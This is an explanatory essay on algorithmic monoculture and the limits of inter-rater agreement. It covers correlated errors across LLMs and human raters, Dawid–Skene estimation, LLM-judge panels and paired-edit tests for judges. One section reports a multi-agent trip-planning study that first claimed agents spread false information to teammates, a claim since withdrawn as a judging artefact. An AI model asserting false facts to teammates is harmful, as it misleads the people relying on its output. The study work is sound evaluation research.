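An LLM can give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one large model at this setting produced 80 different texts. The variation came from how servers group users' requests into batches, and all 1,000 texts were identical once the company removed this effect with software. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%.

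These figures count differences in wording, but two differently worded answers can contain the same label. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the variation that remains at temperature zero is limited to the few items where a model finds two options almost equally likely. A classifier should therefore change its label mainly in borderline cases, so the premise of consistent use is roughly true of one model with one prompt.

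This is much less true of different models and prompts. Lin's 880 depression raters often disagreed about the same person, and commercial moderation systems score the same sentence very differently. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt affects research conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even with the most capable models they tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong when judged against the human labels. Where no effect existed, a dishonest researcher could have found a "significant" one for 94.4% of the hypotheses by choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts.

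The argument therefore holds only if one system dominates or several systems make the same mistakes. As an example of dominance, Creel and Hellman (2022) report in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that over a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same automated system, HireVue, to screen job candidates.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both erred would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. They picked the same one 60% of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

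Researchers have found the same pattern in other tasks:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough estimates of quantities, the average correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme items.
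- In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models classified features of 300 writing systems and all gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items.

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analysed the multiple-choice data with a statistical model that allowed for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative. If models fail together because a case is hard for everyone, human assessors might also have failed on it, so replacing them with one system would have made little difference.

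Difficulty probably does not explain all the errors that systems share. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems already in use. Three systems for recognising spoken digits had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47% on one dataset. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. The researchers also looked at photographs that every system for classifying facial expressions had got wrong, and found them easy to label.

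Most of these tests had an answer key, which contested categories lack. Hiring is a closer comparison, because informed people disagree about who is a good candidate. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

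Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open models to choose between pairs of invented job applicants, before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At least nine of the ten models usually rejected the same applicant in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. The rate would be about 1% if the models chose at random and about 50% if they were identical. Most of the increase came from the models' greater agreement about skills and experience, which employers presumably want. But post-training also made the models less favourable to older applicants. Afterwards, the rate of near-unanimous rejection was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones.

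The evidence that models share errors is therefore fairly strong for factual questions and moderate for hiring. Models disagree enough about depression and hate speech that the argument is safer when it concerns a single dominant system.

### Boundaries that nobody has validated

Few boundaries in psychiatry, content moderation or morality are supported by strong evidence, but they may still be good ones. A pure convention, such as driving on the left, is useful because it is entrenched. The lack of evidence matters when people draw further conclusions from the label.

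An AI system may also apply a boundary that nobody chose. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans. It had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which ambulance scanners stamped on their images, because patients who arrived by ambulance were more likely to have pneumonia. Such a system can be highly reliable across runs, and even accurate at the hospital that trained it, but it will fail elsewhere.

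Creel and Hellman call a decision arbitrary when it does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. They argue that a single employer who decides arbitrarily does not wrong the people it turns away. An employer who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces is foolish, but everyone else can apply to another company. If all employers use software with the same quirk, the other applicants cannot get an interview anywhere. In their view, the moral problem is exclusion from a broad range of opportunities, and it is worse when the exclusion is arbitrary because nothing justifies it.

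### Five assessors or one system

Suppose a person applies to five places and deserves to be accepted at each, and each assessor has a 30% chance of wrongly refusing them. If the assessors err independently, the probability that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five places use one system with the same error rate, it refuses the person everywhere or nowhere, and the probability of refusal everywhere is 30%.

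The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such people.

| Number of places that wrongly refuse the person | Five independent assessors | One system at all five places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 700 |
| 1 | 360 | 0 |
| 2 | 309 | 0 |
| 3 | 132 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 300 |

The expected number of wrongful refusals is 1,500 in both columns, so an audit of each place's error rate would find no difference. Under the single system, more people are never wrongly refused, but 300 people are wrongly refused everywhere, instead of about two. This matters because, for many goods, such as a loan or a place to live, a first acceptance is far more important than a fifth.

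*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect by dividing the observed rate at which the same person fails everywhere by the rate expected if errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. In the example, the ratio for the single system is about 123.

Human assessors are rarely independent, however, so a fair comparison sets the single system against assessors with shared biases. Suppose that the five assessors share a prejudice against half of the applicants. Each refuses people in that half with probability 0.5 and people in the other half with probability 0.1. Their average error rate is still 0.3, but now all five refuse about 1.6% of people, roughly six times the share if their errors were independent.

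Sharing parts of a system has less predictable effects than sharing the whole. Bommasani and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than classifiers trained on different records from the same source. But among their classifiers of celebrity photographs, those built on a shared large pretrained model had less similar failures than those trained from scratch. A shared part alone is therefore weak evidence that two systems will refuse the same people.

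### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the five-assessor calculation assumes a fixed pass mark. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on its list, so someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another. In the calculation, independent assessors leave fewer people with nothing only because they give nearly everyone at least one place.

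This is a good objection for jobs, and it affects how to read a simulation by Kim and colleagues in which each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used an LLM chosen at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and the number of interviews doesn't necessarily determine the number of jobs.

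The objection is weaker for labels without a quota. A platform can ban any number of users, and a questionnaire can flag any number of patients. If five platforms adopt one abuse classifier, wrongly banning one user does not free up an account for another. The calculation therefore suits moderation and diagnosis better than the hiring cases philosophers usually discuss. The exception is diagnosis where treatment is scarce.

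Uniformity can also lower the overall quality of decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms choose in random order, and each hires the top remaining candidate on its list. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own assessors or with a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate.

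If two firms both use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own assessors, the second firm gets its own first choice, unless the other firm has already hired that person. Under the conditions of the model, the first choice from a new ranking is better on average than the second choice from the one already used. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would prefer whatever the other did, even though the two firms would hire better people if neither used it. A perfect algorithm would not have this drawback.

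It is less clear how large the loss might be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best candidates when each used one of the latest models. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

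### What disagreement can reveal

In the five-assessor example, the independent assessors wrongly refuse 832 people at least once, and all but two of them are accepted somewhere else. If they then do well, their records show that the refusals were mistakes. The single system refuses 300 people, and none of them gets a chance to show that the refusal was a mistake, because the system's users can observe only the people it accepted.

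When Kendell and his colleagues showed the same videotapes to American and British psychiatrists, the two groups disagreed about diagnoses, and this exposed a problem in psychiatry. If both countries had used one diagnostic program, there would have been no disagreement to expose the problem, even if the program's concept of schizophrenia had been worse than either group's.

How much useful variation a single system removes depends on how much there was before. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists who judged images of skin conditions, and found that the dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same images even more than the models did. But the models' results were more uniform for darker skin than for lighter skin, whereas the dermatologists' were about equally uniform for all skin tones. A patient with dark skin might therefore benefit less than others from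 a second opinion by another model.

Someone also has to record and investigate disagreement before it can expose an arbitrary boundary. Most cases in which a patient receives two different diagnoses do not lead to research, and psychiatrists disagreed for decades before Kendell's experiment.

### How other practices come to depend on labels

A label can outlast the decision it was made for when it is reused as training data or research data. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using LLMs to label text in social science. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 did not discuss validating the model. This is direct evidence that researchers are encouraging each other to use such labels without checking them, but it does not show how often a particular boundary passes from one dataset to the next.

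Consistency can help a label get into a dataset. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), researchers used GPT models to label distorted patterns of thought, such as expecting disaster, and looked for labels that a model chose repeatedly. They sensibly avoided temperature zero, where consistency would have been trivial. But even at higher temperatures, a label can recur because the model has learned a doubtful convention.

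If developers train a new classifier on an old one's labels, it will tend to learn the old boundary. They may also reject a better classifier if they use the old one as a judge. Kim and colleagues found that LLM judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, since a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. That evidence comes from questions with known answers, so it applies to contested categories only by analogy. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites research that also applies by analogy, which found that models trained on other models' output can lose coverage of rare cases.

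Relying on a single system can also erase records of disagreement. When five moderators split three to two, the vote shows that they disagreed, but a single system's label looks the same whether or not people would have disagreed about the post. A similar problem arose when Jo and colleagues trained 40 models of the same type to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they analysed these models alone, the shared errors were nearly invisible, because cases that all 40 got wrong looked difficult. The similarity showed up only after they added models of other types. Researchers who have only one kind of classifier may likewise wrongly attribute its errors to the difficulty of the cases.

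Categories also change how the people they cover see themselves and behave, and this new behaviour then changes the categories. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality. Psychiatrists began to diagnose it more often in the 1970s, when patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade, the average was 17, and clinicians had come to expect many personalities. A clinician who checked the diagnosis against new patients would have found it increasingly accurate, partly because the diagnosis had influenced those patients.

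Hacking's evidence concerns human classifiers, so it supports a claim about AI only by analogy. An AI system could plausibly strengthen the effect by giving millions of people the same description of themselves, or weaken it by giving them descriptions nobody takes seriously. People may also welcome a label. Hyman notes that a diagnosis of pathological gambling can give people access to treatment and an explanation that reduces blame. Insurers and prosecutors may doubt that gambling is a disorder, but he thinks they are much less likely to question whether pathological gamblers form a distinct class.

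Some people adapt to the procedure without changing the behavior it is supposed to measure. A bully who learns which words a classifier flags can switch to other words. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which people benefit most from such gaming when there is only one test. They add that people can also benefit from it when there are several tests, since someone may do better by gaming one than by improving a little on all of them.

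Institutions are the best documented source of dependence. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe how classifications become hard to see once they are part of the infrastructure that other work relies on. One of their cases is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned everyone to a racial group. The categories were incoherent, and officials sometimes put members of one family in different groups. But the label determined where people could live, where they could go to school and whom they could marry, so they had to deal with it whatever they thought of it.

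Psychiatry provides direct evidence of the same process in a less extreme form. For example, the DSM criteria created an obstacle for drugs to treat the cognitive symptoms of schizophrenia. Hyman adds that DSM diagnoses influence insurance payments, disability decisions and support for children at school, and that trainees memorise them for examinations. Researchers also judged animal models of mental illness by how closely they resembled DSM disorders. Revising the criteria therefore risks making earlier research harder to apply and disrupting many administrative uses. These effects arose without AI, so extending them to AI systems is an inference, though a reasonable one where institutions use the systems' labels in the same ways.

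### The case for consistency

The strongest defence of uniform systems is that people are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums for identical customers. The typical difference between two underwriters was about 55%, roughly five times what the executives had expected, so a customer's premium depended heavily on who happened to handle the file. A prison sentence or diagnosis that depends on such luck is unjust for that reason alone.

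They separate noise from bias, the average error, with a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for a crime is five years. Judges give six years on average, with a standard deviation of two, so their mean squared error is 1² + 2², or 5. A program that always gives seven years has twice their bias but no noise, so its error is 2², or 4. By this measure, the program is better. If it always gave eight years, its error would be 9 and the judges would be better.

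The formula shows that a consistent system can be an improvement even when it is more biased than the people it replaces. But checking whether it is one requires knowing the right sentence, because bias, unlike noise, cannot be measured without a correct answer. For a contested category, an institution may therefore see a large fall in noise without being able to tell whether a larger bias has replaced it. The formula also does not account for how errors are distributed. The five independent assessors and the single system score equally because both arrangements produce 1,500 wrongful refusals.

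Creel and Hellman consider a related defence, that a consistent system at least treats like cases alike. As with reclaimed slurs, that defence depends on which cases count as alike, which they say varies with the purpose of the decision.

Defenders of uniformity can also say that a single rule is easier to inspect and correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when many algorithms interact, nobody can easily trace why a group of people ended up without jobs. With one algorithm, an auditor knows where to look, and a correction reaches everyone at once, whereas retraining thousands of moderators or psychiatrists could take years. Kahneman and his co-authors give a similar answer to the worry that rules will freeze society's values, noting that people can revise the rules.

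This reply is correct about what a uniform system makes possible, but the owner still has to find the fault and have a reason to fix it. Toups and colleagues tracked commercial systems over three years. When Amazon improved its tool for classifying the sentiment of reviews, it corrected 303 errors on one dataset, none of them on a review that both competing systems had also got wrong. Across all the improvements studied, such shared failures made up 27% of the errors that a system could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. Companies were mostly fixing errors where at least one competitor already gave the right answer.

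Dependence on a model's labels also limits how quickly a change can take effect. An operator can replace the model in an afternoon, but revising the benefits, court records and research that its labels have already shaped takes longer.

Creel and Hellman propose keeping algorithms but making their decisions less uniform. Developers can often build several classifiers that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. If each decision used one of them at random, a qualified applicant whom one classifier always rejects would still have a chance elsewhere, and employers would lose little or nothing. This suits hiring, where many qualified people compete and nobody has a right to a particular job, better than it suits moderation, where users need to know in advance what they may say.

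### When each side is right

Uniformity makes sense for a national cut-off for high blood pressure. Doctors can follow people on both sides of the cut-off and count heart attacks, so there will be evidence if it is badly placed. Clinics can compare their results because they use the same definition, and a professional body can move the line when the evidence changes. Uniformity is also preferable for conventions where almost any line would do, and wherever assessors would otherwise differ because of mood, favouritism or prejudice.

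Suppose five large platforms use the same abuse classifier to ban users and to decide their appeals. Nobody can observe what the banned users would have written. There is no quota, so a mistaken ban helps no one else. If employers start to check applicants for bans, and researchers train new classifiers on the banned posts, all the premises of the entrenchment argument hold. The classifier's boundary could then last for years even if most users disliked it.

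The two cases differ in whether people can see what happens on both sides of the line and whether someone has the power and the incentive to move it, not in how consistent the label is. The platforms could keep a common rule and still change their situation considerably. They could send a random sample of cases to reviewers who work independently of the classifier and of each other, keep every reviewer's answer, and let appeals go to a person. This would not settle what counts as abuse, but it would again produce evidence when the boundary is badly drawn.

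## Why agreement with other raters cannot establish correctness

Reviewers need to work independently because the same level of agreement can reflect different levels of accuracy, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two moderators each decide whether 100 posts are abusive, every post has a correct answer, and each moderator judges 80 correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 posts (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on four (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68. If they err on the same 20 posts, they agree on all 100 and kappa reaches its maximum of 1, but neither moderator is any more accurate.

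Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them must be wrong. If two moderators agree on 68 of 100 posts, they have made at least 32 mistakes between them, so their average accuracy is at most 84%. It could be as low as 16%, because they might both be wrong about the 68 posts they agree on. If they agree on all 100, their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies similar reasoning to LLM judges. It finds every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their answers, and the method works whether or not their errors are correlated.

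### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Statisticians can derive a single estimate of accuracy from agreement if they add an assumption. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They intended the method for patient records, but researchers now use it to combine crowdworkers' labels.

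The method starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority's answers. It then estimates how often each rater gives each label to cases with each apparent true label, and uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each label is the true one for each case. This gives more weight to raters who seem accurate. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much. The method requires raters' errors to be independent of one another among cases with the same true label.

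The simplest case has two equally good raters who are as likely to err on a "yes" case as on a "no" case. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a is p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

estimated accuracy = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the independent moderators, a is 0.68, the square root is 0.6, and the estimate is 80%, which is correct. The equation has a second solution, 20%, because two independent raters who are each right 20% of the time would also agree on 68% of cases. The formula therefore also assumes that raters do better than chance.

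The table shows what happens when the moderators share some of their errors. An error correlation of 0 means their errors are independent, and 1 means they always err together. Each moderator's true accuracy is 80% in every row.

| Error correlation | Agreement | Accuracy estimated from agreement | Share of agreed labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 86% | 89% |
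| 0.5 | 84% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 96% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

If the two moderators make all the same errors, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy is 80%. Someone who has only their labels cannot tell which row applies.

The same thing happens with real data. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes three hearing tests that 666 people took. A more authoritative test was also available, so statisticians could compare error rates estimated from agreement with error rates measured against that test.

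| Hearing test | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, measured | Missed cases, estimated | Missed cases, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

Spencer explains why such estimates tend to overstate accuracy. The calculation finds whatever hidden division of people into two groups best accounts for the pattern of agreement, then measures each test against that division. Under fairly general conditions, this division makes the tests' error rates look as small as possible, but it may not separate people with hearing loss from people without it. Similarly, if three moderators all judged abuse by looking for swear words, the calculation would divide posts by whether they contain swearing, and the moderators would appear excellent at detecting abuse.

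### What extra information could repair the estimate

Two raters' answers to a yes-or-no question provide three independent pieces of data, because the counts of the four possible combinations of answers must add up to the total. The general model has five unknowns: the share of true "yes" cases and two error rates for each rater. With a third rater, there are seven pieces of data and seven unknowns, which is enough for an estimate but generally leaves no data to check whether the errors are independent. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which analyses the three-test case, concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

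Another option is to add a second population. Spencer describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair used 411 American trials for burglary and car theft with verdicts from both the judge and the jury. They assumed that judges had the same error rates for both crimes, and that juries did too, but that the share of guilty defendants differed. This gave them six pieces of data for six unknowns. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges convicted none of the innocent ones. The second estimate had a standard error of 40 percentage points, so it means very little.

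Adding the second crime made the equations solvable, but it did not make the judge and jury independent, because they heard the same witnesses and a convincing liar could have misled both. Spencer also points out that "guilty" has two meanings. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it, the right verdict is "guilty" in fact and "not guilty" in law. No pattern of agreement between judges and juries can show which meaning the verdicts should follow.

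Shared errors can be hard to detect from the ratings alone. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried the standard checks on about half a million simulated datasets. Each contained results from four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The checks identified that pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and 50% to 65% of the time they flagged the other two tests, which shared no errors. Ignoring the shared errors typically made the tests that had them look about nine percentage points better at detecting the disease than they were.

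Statisticians can instead build the dependence into the model, as Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues do in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026). This works best when someone knows how the tests operate and can specify in advance which are likely to fail together.

The most direct remedy is to test raters on cases with trusted answers, which shows how often they err and whether they err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend this for panels of LLM judges. For a contested category, however, the trusted answers usually come from more raters. They can provide an independent check only if they rest on something else, such as a later outcome, or if they are not in dispute. Nearly everyone accepts that a death threat is abusive, for instance, but a judge's accuracy on death threats is weak evidence about its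 accuracy on political insults.

### Panels of models

Developers often ask several LLM judges to vote, hoping that models from different companies will correct each other. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine models from seven families was worth. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6.

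If the nine model judges had erred independently, apart from finding the same items difficult, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the simple majority vote, at 70.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more similar.

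Some of these "errors" may be defensible answers, because the 100 people disagreed on many of the items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges, so ambiguity does not explain all of the dependence.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were even more strongly correlated among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the reference answer in 91% to 93% of comparisons between two replies, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. The result hardly changed after adjusting for how difficult five smaller models found each item. In Jo and colleagues' re-analysis of multiple-choice tests, by contrast, difficulty explained much of the similarity between models.

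### How reference labels mislead

Comparing a model with human labels has the same weakness as comparing it with other models, since the labels are ratings too. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers have mostly validated LLM judges by their correlation with human judgements. They cite a review of twenty years of such judgements in language research, which found that instructions were vague and that studies defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all. In hate speech research, too, 23 of the 135 datasets that Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* had no reported definition of what the annotators were supposed to label.

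Majority voting makes disputed labels look settled. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A model trained on the majority labels was 69% accurate overall, but its accuracy was about 80% on test posts where the annotators had been unanimous and 58% on the others.

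HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that had led them to their label. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts where the choice was between "hate speech" and "offensive". Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58% had in common more than half of the words that either had highlighted. This suggests that they noticed the same evidence but drew the line in different places, though carelessness is hard to rule out with only three annotators per post.

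The model may be only partly responsible for its 58%. Suppose that 60% of potential annotators would call a certain post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. The majority of three randomly chosen annotators would label it hate speech about 65% of the time and offensive about 35% of the time. Even a model that always predicted the more popular answer would be marked wrong on about a third of such posts. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, cites research in which changing the members of a simulated jury changed 14% of its toxicity decisions.

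Some benchmarks, including ETHICS, exclude disputed items. The effect can be small. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents act when there are risks, researchers had people label 251 sampled items and dropped eight, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. Selection matters more when models help to decide which labels to keep. *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026) describes a benchmark of emotional attitudes in Chinese text that kept 51,823 of 60,000 candidates, many of them because two models had given the same label. Experts accepted 92% of a sample of those labels. The mistakes were concentrated in ambiguous cases, especially strong sarcasm and reversals of stance. On items where sarcasm was mislabelled, a new model that misreads it in the same way will score higher than one that reads it correctly.

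Correcting the labels can introduce its own bias. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined the 46 items in one dataset on which GPT-4o or o3-mini had disagreed with the annotators. It found that many of the mistakes were the annotators', and suggested that GPT-4o's real accuracy was 91%. But checking only disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it, because it misses cases where the model and the annotator made the same mistake. The paper speculated that such cases were very rare, because items on which everyone agrees are probably easier.

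Labels can also be predictable from features that have little to do with the construct. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues audited five public sets of labels that researchers use to validate LLM judges. They trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Four of the sets record which of two replies is better, and the predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of those labels, compared with 50% for guessing. The fifth set contains ratings of individual replies, and there the predictors did only slightly better than chance.

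The makers of RewardBench, one of the four benchmarks, tried to prevent judges from succeeding by favouring long replies by requiring the better reply to be no longer than the worse one. As a result, always choosing the shorter reply is right 59.7% of the time. The highest figure, 67%, came from MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. People may have liked length itself, or longer answers may have been more complete. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the possible explanations.

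A judge that matches 95% of RewardBench's labels must be responding to more than length. The finding casts the most doubt on small differences between judges, since one judge could score a few points higher than another by favoring shorter answers more strongly.

### Three judges and the wrong question

In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that AI agents working in a team spread false information when each could read everything the others wrote. Sharing every message raised the team's "hallucination rate" from 0.49 to 0.66. Rodrigues has since withdrawn that interpretation in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

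In the teams planning trips, the booking agent's instructions gave the wrong city, while its teammates knew the right one. The LLM judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, so it could mark a planner as hallucinating for writing that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona.

The June experiment had not saved the agents' messages, so Rodrigues re-examined a later version, in which sharing messages had raised the rate by 0.27. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba labelled whether each message asserted a wrong fact or only attributed it to someone else. When Rodrigues counted both, as the original judge had, the three models' labels showed an increase of 0.20, most of the original 0.27. When only assertions counted, the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. By majority vote, the three models found that 49 of the 50 messages from teammates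 who had seen the wrong city attributed it to another source, and that none asserted it.

The judges agreed with each other about equally well on whether a message mentioned a wrong fact (kappa 0.78) and whether it asserted one (kappa 0.76). Their level of agreement therefore did not reveal that the first question was the wrong one for measuring hallucination.

The new labels also come from LLMs, and Rodrigues is still waiting for human labels to check them. In further trials in November, sharing messages lowered the rate of false assertions by 0.05 when two Claude judges both had to find a false assertion for it to count, but raised the rate by 0.02 when one judge's label was enough. The original claim is no longer supported, but it is still unclear whether sharing messages has some small effect on what agents assert.

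### What agreement is good for

Checking for low agreement is an easy way to find unclear instructions. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how models clarify scientific problems, an annotator scored five trial cases before the main ones. The researchers had already agreed on the expected scores for these cases, and they rewrote the instructions where the annotator's scores differed. Chen and colleagues found a gap in their own instructions when three annotators judged whether edits to a sentence made it claim more than before. For 46 edits meant to leave the claim unchanged, one annotator said that 32 changed it, while the other two almost never said so. The instructions did not specify whether describing something more precisely adds to a claim. Chen and colleagues excluded those edits instead of letting the majority decide.

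Comparing a system with itself can expose a fragile configuration. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing only how the scoring software handled unreadable answers moved a model's accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on identical outputs. In Rodrigues's later trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed poorly with its own earlier labels after the prompt was reworded (kappa = 0.33). As with the depression raters, this instability was a useful warning. Its main cause was a length limit that cut off many of the model's replies, and the software had counted the missing labels as "not flagged".

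Agreement can also support a conclusion when there is good reason to think the raters' errors are independent. If two moderators applying a yes-or-no label err independently and are each right 80% of the time, a label they agree on is right 94% of the time. If three such moderators agree, the label is right over 98% of the time. The reason to think errors are independent has to come from outside the agreement, for example from trusted cases on which the raters' errors did not coincide, or from their using methods that fail for different reasons. Using models from different companies is not enough, since the two judges with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

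Even dependent judges can help reviewers decide which cases need a closer look. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and matched the human majority on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% when the judges were split. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with the split items, but would then miss the 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

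## Tests that separate a correct classifier from an agreeing one

Kohli could count those 29 unanimous mistakes only because 100 people had already judged every item, and a "mistake" was simply a verdict that differed from the human majority's. More verdicts of the same kind would not have settled who was right. Better evidence comes from changing a case and seeing whether the verdict changes accordingly, or from checking the label against information the raters did not have.

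### Changing the case

The paired test in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses two sets of edits. Edits in the first set leave the correct verdict as it was, and edits in the second set change it. The test produces two figures:

S (invariance) = share of edits in the first set after which the judge keeps its verdict

R (construct sensitivity) = share of edits in the second set after which the judge changes its verdict

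Suppose the label is harassment and the message reads "Call me back tonight". Changing "tonight" to "this evening" belongs in the first set. Adding an earlier message in which the recipient told the sender never to contact her again belongs in the second. A judge that answers "not harassment" with and without that earlier message is not using the fact that decides the case.

Neither figure limits the other, because each depends on a different set of edits. A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two figures would give both judges 0.5, although neither responds to what the message means. A judge that keeps 95% of its verdicts in the first set might change 10% or 90% of them in the second. Developers can therefore train a judge to ignore length and formatting until S reaches 1 without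 making it any better at detecting edits that matter.

Chen and colleagues ran the test on overclaiming in science, where a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits widened a claim, for example by turning "some" into "all". Others strengthened it, for example by deleting "may". A third group changed the formatting, the order of clauses or the formality of the sentence, which should have made no difference. Three annotators compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which was the original. The researchers used an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, and they dropped any type of edit with average agreement below 75%.

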